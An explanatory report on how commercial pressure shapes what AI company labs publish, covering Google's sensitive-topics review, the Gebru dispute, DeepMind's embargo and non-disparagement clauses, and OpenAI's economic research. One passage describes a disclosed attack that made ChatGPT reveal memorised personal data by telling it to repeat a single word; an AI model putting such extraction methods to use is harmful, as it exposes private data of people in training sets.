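# Pressure on company AI labs to present favourable results, and its effect on the quality of their publications

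## How company labs publish research and what they gain from good results

Many of the best-known findings in artificial intelligence come from company labs, which are research groups inside firms that sell AI systems or use them in their products. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other developers each run one. Researchers in these labs write papers on new methods. They also publish much of the first evidence on how well a new system works and what harm it may do, because few other people can test it before release.

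Customers and officials then rely on that evidence. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers released with their models and interviewed ten developer employees. They describe adopting a system based on the developer's own figures as common practice, partly because reading a figure takes no computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can also use benchmarks (fixed tests for scoring and comparing AI systems) to help decide which models pose the widest risks.

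### From experiment to publication

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot that answers patients' medical questions. Its lab has built a new version that the researchers think is better.

Research at a company lab begins with choosing a question. An obvious one is whether the new version of a model answers more questions correctly. Whether it talks more people out of seeing a doctor is an equally good question, but nobody may ever ask it, because managers decide where staff time and computing go. An employee of one commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Lawyers can also have a say at this stage. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount four Meta employees' allegations to the US Congress that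 the company had deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta answered that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

The team next chooses a baseline, the existing method it will compare the new one against. This could be last year's version of its own chatbot, a rival's current one, or a panel of doctors. The team also chooses the benchmark, the number of attempts each system gets, and the threshold at which it will call a difference real. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call such choices "design bias" when they tilt a study towards one answer, and they give an example from Meta's own research that depends only on the threshold.

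A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If they test many outcomes they should correct for that, because some outcome will look significant by luck. In a 2010 study of well-being, Facebook researchers accepted benefits at p below 0.1. In a 2024 study of the 2020 US election, Meta staff and academics found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After correction the p-value was 0.076, so they did not count the effect as significant. It would have counted under the 2010 rule, which shows that the choice of threshold can decide whether a result is called significant. But the stricter rule is the right one for a study with many outcomes, and different people wrote the two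 papers fourteen years apart, so this is weak evidence that anyone at Meta chose a threshold to get the result they wanted.

The draft then goes to internal publication review, the approval that a company requires before its researchers may submit or post a paper. Practice differs between firms, but typically a research manager checks the paper's quality and looks for anything a competitor could use, lawyers look for trade secrets and for sentences that a plaintiff might quote, and communications staff consider how the press might cover it. Any of them may ask for changes, and the company can delay or refuse the paper. University scientists rarely need their employer's permission to publish. Company scientists also tend to work under non-disclosure agreements, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, so an author whose paper is blocked cannot easily tell anyone.

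Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, left Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, for Anthropic in March 2025. In the post *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably harder over several years, and that outsiders could not tell because they saw only the papers Carlini had forced through. Carlini asked for scientific papers "without the puff of a PR release" and without a lawyer's hedging, but kept the specific complaints private, so readers cannot tell how much harder approval became.

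What survives review can come out in several forms, and outsiders check them very unevenly.

| Form | What people outside the company check before release |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Referees, usually two or more researchers in the field, read the manuscript for a journal or conference. They seldom rerun the experiments. |
| Preprint (a paper on a public server such as arXiv) | Moderators screen for subject and form. Nobody referees the content. |
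| System card (a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) | No journal or referee is involved. Some developers let outside groups test the model and describe what they found. |
| Blog post | Nothing. |

Labs often publish the same result in more than one form. The blog post and the preprint may appear on launch day and the refereed version months later, after customers and reporters have read the result. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a separate risk report that it expects to renew every three to six months. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists two government institutes, one British and one American, and the evaluation group METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models.

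Peer review is the strictest of these checks, but it covers only what the authors submit. Meta and a group of academics preregistered their studies of the 2020 election by posting dated plans of their analyses in advance. They cited these plans as assurance that they had hidden no results. It later emerged that Meta had run 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Meta and the academics had not disclosed the measures when they published, so the referees and editors could not allow for them.

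### What a good result is worth

Large sums are at stake for company labs. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Buyers choosing between two similar models will look at published scores, and so will investors, so every developer has a reason to want its model to have the highest scores at launch.

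Researchers also have a personal financial stake in their company's success. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Holdings vary widely, and at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. These holdings are a conflict of interest because they could influence how employees do or judge research, but that isn't evidence that they have changed any paper. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Promotion is a smaller but perhaps steadier incentive, since the managers who decide on it are often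 responsible for the product as well.

Bad results can also harm the company that publishes them. Its own paper can give regulators the evidence of harm they need before they act, and plaintiffs can use it in a lawsuit. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its models could develop faster than its safety measures, raising the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". US rules require any company that sells shares to list such risks, so the passage is not an admission, but it does describe how a safety problem could lead to a loss.

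Publishing good results can also help a lab's rivals. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and competitors built businesses on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 (quoted by Slashdot). According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the newspaper reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its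 teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

### Distortion without false data

These pressures can distort the published record even when every figure in it is true. The medical chatbot illustrates four ways this can happen.

Suppression means withholding or delaying a finding because it is unwelcome to the company. Suppose a lab discovers that the new version of its model misses the warning signs of a stroke more often than the old one did, and managers hold the paper until after the launch, or permanently. The classic industrial cases are asbestos makers, who were among the first to notice that the fibres damaged lungs, and ExxonMobil, whose scientists had accurately forecast global warming by the late 1970s. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the leaks from Meta as a sign that technology companies have suppressed much more research. They may well be right, but nobody outside the companies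 can count the unreleased work.

In selective reporting, a company publishes the better results from a larger set without saying so. Suppose a lab compares its chatbot with an equally good rival on 20 separate tests. If luck alone produces a "significant" win on one test in twenty, the chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The lab then publishes only that test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect similar selection behind a paper by Facebook employees, which reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts. The company had acted on a surge during the 2020 protests, and hate speech then subsided on all platforms, so almost any measure begun at the peak would have seemed to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper on a measure that failed, and they think it more likely that some measures failed than that the first attempt succeeded.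 They present this as their own judgement, which can't be confirmed without the company's internal records.

Spin is wording that makes a result sound better than the data support. For example, a new model might answer 82 of 100 questions correctly where the old one answered 80, a gap well within chance, and the abstract might call this "a step towards physician-level accuracy". Internal review can encourage spin. The Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin quoted a senior Google manager who told researchers working on one study to "take great care to strike a positive tone"; Google declined to comment.

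The last of the four is withheld methods. The company reports that its chatbot scored 92% on a set of patients' questions but does not release the questions, the model or the instructions it ran with. The score may be accurate, but without these materials nobody else can tell whether the questions were easy or were in the chatbot's training data. The result also lacks reproducibility, the ability of others to obtain it from the published method, code and data.

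Scientific misconduct rules deal mainly with fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and much of what the lab did in these examples would not break them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues focus on this gap. They argue that even when everyone involved is honest, companies influence research by selecting which questions get staff, which designs get used, which papers are released, and which academics get grants. For example, drug companies once funded heart researchers whose methods tended to find drugs for irregular heartbeat safe and effective, and the money helped make both the researchers and their methods prominent. A companion study of who publishes on social media, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), also traces bias to misaligned incentives that need no fraud. Carlini, writing from inside a company, says that "a company doesn't want anything" and that what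 matters is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard.

The argument is weaker for AI, because most of its cases come from social media, tobacco, oil and soft drinks, and the prediction of "much the same" from AI rests largely on analogy. Only Meta knows what Facebook shows its users, but anyone with a subscription can question a commercial chatbot and score the replies. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content in far more detail than developers had. But outsiders could not make up for missing disclosures on training data, energy use or the people who label the data. The analogy with oil and tobacco is strongest for these undisclosed facts, and for internal experiments and unreleased models.

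### What speaks for the companies

Academics also have reasons to prefer positive results. The science writer Stuart Ritchie, in a column quoted by The Next Web's *AI research is a dumpster fire and Google's holding the matches* (2022), argued that referees and editors everywhere are more likely to favour papers with positive or exciting results. Students who want jobs in industry need such papers to get hired. Organisations with nothing to sell don't always report more than companies do, either. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers gave on social impacts when they released a model, on a scale from 0 to 3. Companies and non-profit groups both averaged 0.56, and universities averaged 0.77. A lack of staff and good tests must explain part of these low scores. It explains less of why developers largely stopped reporting environmental impacts after the third quarter of 2023.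 One commercial developer's employee told the interviewers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". If a university team buries a result, another team can often run the experiment, but outsiders can't do this when a single company holds the data.

Some secrecy is justified. A paper on how to strip a chatbot's safeguards can serve as instructions until the developer fixes the flaw, and computer security researchers have long agreed to wait for the fix before they publish. Users' conversations are private. A firm that pays for a new training method has the usual claim to keep it from competitors, and might not pay for the next one otherwise. Carlini, who objected to DeepMind's rules, accepts some secrecy too. By Carlini's account, Anthropic keeps work on better models and product design unpublished as business, but publishes safety findings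 as research because safety should not be a competitive advantage. Carlini was new to Anthropic when giving this account and admits to having received special assurances. The distinction is still a useful test, since it easily justifies withholding a training method but justifies withholding a known weakness only until it is fixed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to end collaboration between companies and universities either, because joint projects give academics data that they could not otherwise get.

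A bad reputation also harms companies. Customers who find that a model falls short of its advertised scores will trust the next set less, and researchers who want to publish can leave. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Zeki that Nolan reported. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have contributed, though current and former staff also blamed low morale and the appeal of shares in rivals that had not yet gone public. Companies have more reason to worry about their reputation when they are likely to be caught. An inflated score is likely to be noticed if thousands of people will try the product within a week, but there is almost no chance that outsiders will notice a company withholding a study that only its authors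 and their managers know about.

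## Google's internal review of its researchers' papers, 2020 to 2026

Outsiders know more about internal publication review at Google than at any other AI developer, mainly because Google's researchers took their complaints to reporters in 2020, 2025 and November 2026. Google held work back in those years for both reputational and competitive reasons. A finding might embarrass the company or help somebody sue it, or a rival might use a paper to build a better product. The reputational motive does more damage to the published record because it removes bad news in particular, while the competitive motive hides successes as well.

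### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had long checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets. In 2020 it also began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up a "sensitive" subject. Dave and Dastin revealed the policy for Reuters that December, drawing on internal webpages, and three employees told them it had begun in June. The sensitive subjects included face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that judges people's feelings or opinions), any sorting of people by race, gender or politics, and bias in Google's own services. There were dozens of others, including the oil industry, China, insurance and self-driving cars.

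Google explained on one of the webpages that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could now raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. This is true of some AI research. For example, an ethics board might well want to review, before it starts, a project that guesses people's politics from their faces. But early consultation can also discourage researchers from studying a question at all, which leaves no draft to compare with a published version.

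Dave and Dastin could make at least part of that comparison for a few papers that Google's reviewers changed later in the process. They found three cases in which the company had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems, which choose what each user sees on services such as YouTube | "Concerns" that the technology can promote disinformation, "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and political polarisation. The draft mentioned YouTube. | The systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". No Google product appears. | A draft and internal correspondence |
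| AI for understanding a foreign language | A plainer reference to mistakes that Google Translate was making | The authors used Google Translate. A separate sentence mentions a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations". | One unnamed source |
| Language models that repeat private or copyrighted text from their training data | The leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. | The technical finding remains, without the legal risks. | One unnamed source on the wording, internal correspondence on the length of the review |

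The change to the recommender paper is the most serious, because it turned a warning about unfair results into a statement that the technology can promote fairness. The manager who asked for a positive tone had added that this "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges", and the published abstract still includes the complaint that companies fix such problems one at a time and seldom involve users. But the final version did not credit the Google researchers, for reasons that Reuters could not establish, so readers had no way of knowing that employees of YouTube's owner had worked on the paper or that a Google manager had asked for changes to it.

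The Google Translate edit did little harm by comparison. The researchers reported fixing inaccurate translations, so an attentive reader can work out that Google Translate had produced some.

The third paper took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. The researchers had shown that a language model could reveal personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel that it had memorised in training. Google's lawyers had the copyright finding removed. Their worry was understandable, since a plaintiff could quote an employee's sentence about copyright infringement as an admission. But readers lost a warning from the people who best understood the leak, some years before authors and publishers began suing AI developers over this problem. The lawyers also changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Nicholas Carlini, the paper's lead author, who later complained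 about approvals at DeepMind, described the edits in an email to colleagues that Reuters reported in February 2021. Because Carlini is named and gave the exact words, his account is better evidence than an anonymous summary.

The motive for the edits to all three papers was reputational or legal, and none of the edits protected a method that a competitor could copy. Mitchell, a senior scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was one of four staff researchers who told Dave and Dastin that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Google declined to comment to Reuters, but Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of its AI research, had said that month that the company supported AI ethics scholarship. Dean counted more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects. Three altered papers are few compared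 with that total, but they are only the ones that leaked, so nobody can calculate from them how often reviewers softened a finding.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethics team. In the autumn of 2020, they finished a critical survey of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine. The survey came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

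In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that developers were building ever larger language models without first considering the harm they might do. Training used a great deal of energy, and the people who would suffer most from climate change were the least likely to benefit from a better model of English. Text collected from the web carried racist and sexist language into the models, and the collections had grown too large for anyone to document. The authors called the models "stochastic parrots" because they believed the models string words together according to how often those words have occurred together before, with no reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning themselves. They thought this would lead people to trust fluent text that nobody had meant or checked.

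Dean gave Google's account in an email to staff, which he then made public. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks for this review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers later judged that it fell below Google's standard because it ignored too much relevant research. He said it omitted later gains in efficiency from its discussion of large models' energy use, and recent work on reducing bias from its discussion of bias. In a statement quoted by Dave and Dastin, Dean also objected that the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them.

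Gebru gives a different account, in which her manager had approved the paper through the usual internal system in October. In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names, and Gebru could not find out who had objected. Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and what they had said, and that otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in the research division, criticising Google's treatment of her and its efforts on diversity. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing the mailing-list message as a reason for not waiting. Google maintains that she resigned, but Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

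The two sides agree on most of the emails but disagree about whether Gebru's conditional offer to leave counted as a resignation. Google's reasons for refusing the paper matter more to the quality of its publications, and the missed deadline is the weakest of them. Members of Gebru's team responded that just under half of all papers reached Google's approval system with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote publicly that reviewers had checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. If they were right, Google held this paper to a deadline it didn't normally enforce and a standard for literature reviews it didn't normally apply.

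Dean's complaint about missing research was stronger. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited a 2019 estimate that one especially heavy training project had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 a mostly Google team that included Dean calculated that the true figure was about 88 times lower, because the 2019 researchers had misjudged both the method and the efficiency of Google's machines. At least one number in the paper was therefore badly wrong, but Google published the correction only after the dispute, and much of the information behind it had been in Google's hands. Reviewers normally respond to a missing citation or a doubtful number by asking for a revision. Kacholia instead asked the researchers to withdraw the paper or take Google's name off it, which would not have corrected anything. The conference's referees accepted the paper, and the researchers noted in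 the acknowledgements that some co-authors had removed their names because their employer required it.

Nobody at Google argued that the paper gave away a trade secret, so competition was not the motive. Concern for Google's reputation is a more likely one, though the managers may also have sincerely thought the paper unfair. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. If the managers wanted to suppress the paper, they failed, because the dispute brought it far more readers than a conference survey normally gets.

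About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, and promised to investigate. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

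In the same month, Google told staff that it would simplify the approval of papers, introduce a new procedure for sensitive departures, and consider progress on diversity when it assessed its vice presidents. Reuters obtained a recording of a staff meeting at which Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review was confusing and said that he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, another research executive, promised a questionnaire by the middle of the year that would sort projects by risk, so that most papers would need no extra vetting. These were sensible responses to complaints about delay and confusion, but readers would still not have known when a lawyer had reworded a paper, and authors still had nobody outside Google to appeal to. A year later, the company refused to release criticism that some of its employees had written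 of its chip-design paper in *Nature*.

### DeepMind's publication rules in 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Google merged its Brain research group, where Gebru had worked, into DeepMind. The combined lab's main product is Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind had become more focused on improving and selling Gemini, and some researchers thought this was pushing out the long-term science that had attracted academics to the lab.

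The *Financial Times* reported on 1 April 2025 that DeepMind had also tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic", and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* described the effect as a ban on papers that would reveal secrets about Gemini, with delays for others.

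The six-month embargo is an understandable competitive measure. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez traced it to Google's experience with the transformer. Six months is a long time in AI, but the paper still appears afterwards, and its account of the technology should be just as accurate.

DeepMind was reportedly reluctant to publish work that made Gemini look weak. The motive is both reputational and competitive, because a bad comparison embarrasses Google and may also lose it customers. But such a comparison gives rivals no method to copy, so the argument from the transformer doesn't apply. Holding back only unfavourable results can also mislead readers, whereas an embargo on all results only delays them. Suppose that DeepMind compares Gemini with an equally good rival 40 times, and each model wins 20. If DeepMind embargoes all 40 results for six months, readers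 get the right answer six months late. If managers instead release the 20 wins and only 5 of the losses, Gemini wins 80% of the published comparisons, and readers may wrongly conclude that it is the better model even though each published result is accurate.

A third kind of refusal fits neither motive very well. According to Sherwood News, the scientists said that DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. It reportedly blocked a paper on a vulnerability in ChatGPT, for example, because publishing it might look like hostile tit-for-tat. A company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have published the paper quickly. Perhaps DeepMind's managers expected OpenAI's researchers to start publishing on Gemini's weaknesses in return. If each lab holds back research on the other's flaws, customers of both lose one of the few groups with the skill and computing power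 to find them.

A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the lab does not block papers on security flaws, but publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy that gives the affected company time to fix the flaw first. There is good evidence that it has done so. In November 2023 Carlini and colleagues at DeepMind and several universities described how they had made ChatGPT reveal memorised training data, including personal details, by telling it to repeat a single word forever. They had warned OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. This makes a general ban on such papers very unlikely, but DeepMind could still have blocked the one that the scientists described.

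DeepMind acknowledged the wider change in its policy, according to ITdaily, but pointed out that it still shared much of its research. *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the newspaper report on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, reports that the company also argued that it publishes hundreds of papers a year, and that researchers waste less effort if they learn early which work they will be able to publish. The second argument is a good one for the researchers. The number of papers is irrelevant, because a lab could publish hundreds and still leave out the few in which its product does badly.

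Some outside critics had their own interests at stake. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, told The Next Web that the restrictions would stifle innovation, but a small company that builds on other people's published methods would naturally like Google to keep publishing them. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described a general habit among AI companies, including DeepMind, of keeping private what they might once have shared, and blamed it for slowing the exchange of ideas.

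Seven unnamed scientists can establish that a rule exists, especially when several of them describe it in the same way and the company then confirms a change. They can also report what managers told them. The reporters knew who they were and could check that they had worked where they said. But the seven cannot say how many papers DeepMind blocked, because each saw only part of the lab, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a newspaper than people whose papers went through without trouble.

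The unnamed scientists' accounts are weakest as evidence of motive. An author whose paper has just been refused may misjudge the reason, and a manager who called the paper weak may have meant it. Former employees may have joined a competitor, and readers can't allow for that without knowing their names. Nor can readers tell whether the seven include people who had already complained in public, in which case two apparently separate accounts would partly come from the same people. For the recommender paper in 2020, Reuters could compare a draft with the published text, so anyone who doubted the employees could check the wording. No such pair of texts has come out for the papers that DeepMind is said to have held back. There is therefore good evidence that stricter rules existed in 2025, but the claim that DeepMind used them to protect Gemini's image, though plausible, is much less certain.

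### The dispute over contracts in 2026

In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles public policy and government relations. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the systems it was supposed to examine, Blueprint for Free Speech reported in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Nobody has pointed to a paper that the move changed, but it puts people who study the harms of Google's AI under managers who have an interest in the company's reputation, because their job includes its standing with governments.

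The next public dispute was about what researchers may say outside their papers. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli governments (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Liguori has not alleged that anyone at Google blocked or altered a paper. But by giving interviews, she broke a clause in her contract that barred her from ever criticising the company, even after she left.

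A promise not to criticise a company is called a non-disparagement clause. It goes further than a non-disclosure agreement, which covers only confidential information. Suppose a former DeepMind researcher writes on a blog that a new paper on Gemini used an unfairly weak baseline. The researcher has criticised Google without revealing a secret, since the paper is public. Much of what outsiders know about Google's internal review came from people who made such criticisms, so a clause that keeps them quiet also makes the review harder to examine.

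Other employees then checked their own contracts and reportedly found similar lifetime clauses (Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026). On 3 November the *Washington Post* reported that staff were asking Google to remove the clauses. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). The two described an internal discussion group where dozens of colleagues had taken part and some had compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*. One of them said that leaks and public statements were often the only way for people to find out about harms (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

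Google answered that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed its terms for new ones. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." But The A.V. Club reported in *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* that the company had not rewritten its existing contracts. An executive told UK staff that Google would not use the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, presented this assurance as Google backing down under pressure from Liguori. But Google's answer to the *Post* suggests that it had never enforced the clause, in which case the assurance changed little.

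The staff's objection to this answer is reasonable. An executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract is to change, and this one covers only people who have already left. It does not help a researcher who still works at DeepMind and thinks a published result is misleading. British whistleblowing law may override the clause for some disclosures, but few people would want to be the first to test that against a company of Google's size. Liguori said that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". One of the anonymous employees concluded that if Google cannot enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate. The clause may instead be standard wording, copied from one contract to the next for years without anyone thinking about it, but that is harder to believe now that staff have objected and the company has removed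 the wording for new hires only.

The evidence that the clause exists is very strong. A reporter saw a contract, a named former employee described hers, and Google took the clause for granted in its reply. It is less clear how many people the clause binds. International Business Times wrote of "some London-based employees", while The A.V. Club, retelling the story later, applied it to DeepMind's staff in general. The effect on research is even less clear. Two employees say the clause discourages people from speaking, and it probably does, but nobody has identified a criticism of a Google paper that went unpublished because of it, and there would be very few such examples to find if the clause worked well.

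On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked a British government body to order a ballot on union recognition at DeepMind. The ballot would cover roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said managers had refused to negotiate and left the matter to human resources as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith from the outset and listened to employees on both sides. The campaign grew out of objections to military contracts, and winning it would not by itself give researchers a say over their papers. If the law compels a British employer to recognise a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over publication review.

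## OpenAI's research on AI and the economy

The complaint at OpenAI was that a whole team had drifted from research towards advocacy, whereas Google's researchers complained mostly about particular papers. The team's economists study how AI affects jobs, companies and productivity. Their results matter to OpenAI because governments are more likely to tax or restrict a technology that puts many people out of work.

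### The departures of 2024 and 2025

*WIRED* magazine reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research that showed AI could harm the economy. The magazine relied on four unnamed sources, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*, and at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration. Some people who spoke to the magazine thought the company preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives the fullest retelling.

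One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025 and now works for METR. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other outlets made the claim stronger than his reported words. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* said the team was "pretty much functioning as" the company's advocacy arm, and Futurism called it a propaganda arm.

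Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message seen by *WIRED* that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was also "the leading actor" in bringing AI into the world, and so "expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that a company whose product puts people out of work should do something about it as well as publish a paper. An economist on the team could also take it to mean that OpenAI must hold back bad news until it has a remedy to announce.

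OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told *WIRED* that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Both accounts could be true, since a team can take on more topics while publishing less about an unwelcome one.

Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who became known for political damage control. OpenAI's economists therefore work under global affairs, much as Google's AI responsibility team has since its move, though nobody has identified a paper that Lehane changed.

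The economists had belonged to a group led by Miles Brundage until shortly before he resigned in October 2024. Brundage advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work). In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI was now "so high-profile, and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits reasonable, but the limits had "become too much" for him.

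Reporters later cited this as an early sign of the problem Cunningham described. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brundage did not say that OpenAI had blocked bad news in particular, and he had other reasons to leave. One was to be less biased, since he had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was "sure there has been some bias". His admission is more credible because he still recommended working there and so had no obvious grudge.

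Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that OpenAI had offered Miles Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence. Meyer also recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner did not need OpenAI's permission to publish, so such pressure can reach research that internal review does not cover.

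### What the economists have published

No paper that OpenAI blocked has come out, so the best available way to test the charge is to examine what the company did publish. Before Cunningham left, its researchers had published an influential 2023 paper on which tasks language models could affect, a study of how people use ChatGPT, and GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks. METR's page *Tom Cunningham* lists the ChatGPT study among his work.

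The main report since then is Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* applies the same method to the European Union. Two studies cover staff who use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own job. International Business Times' *OpenAI Found That AI Is Blurring Career Boundaries* (2026) describes the first, and OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes the second. The team also released a dataset, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), and worked with the job site Upwork to study freelancers for OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*.

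| Publication | Question and data | Headline finding | Job losses or other costs in that finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task exposure, 2023 | Which tasks could language models affect? People and GPT-4 rated tasks from a US database of occupations. | About 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. | Possible disruption, with no estimate of losses |
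| ChatGPT use, September 2025 | What do people use ChatGPT for? Software sorted a sample of messages. | More than 70% of use had nothing to do with work. | None |
| GDPval, September 2025 | Can AI match professionals? Experts compared their work on tasks from 44 occupations. | The best model did as well or better on just under half the tasks. | None, though it suggests AI could replace some work |
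| Time savings, December 2025 | How much time does AI save at work? Business users gave their own estimates. | 40 to 60 minutes a day | None |
| US jobs, April 2026 | Which jobs may AI change first? Ratings of 921 occupations, and ChatGPT use. | 18% of jobs are at higher risk of automation, 24% may decline and 12% may grow. | Yes, as risks |
| EU jobs, June 2026 | The same question for the EU | 14% have higher potential for automation and 12% may grow. | Yes, as risks |
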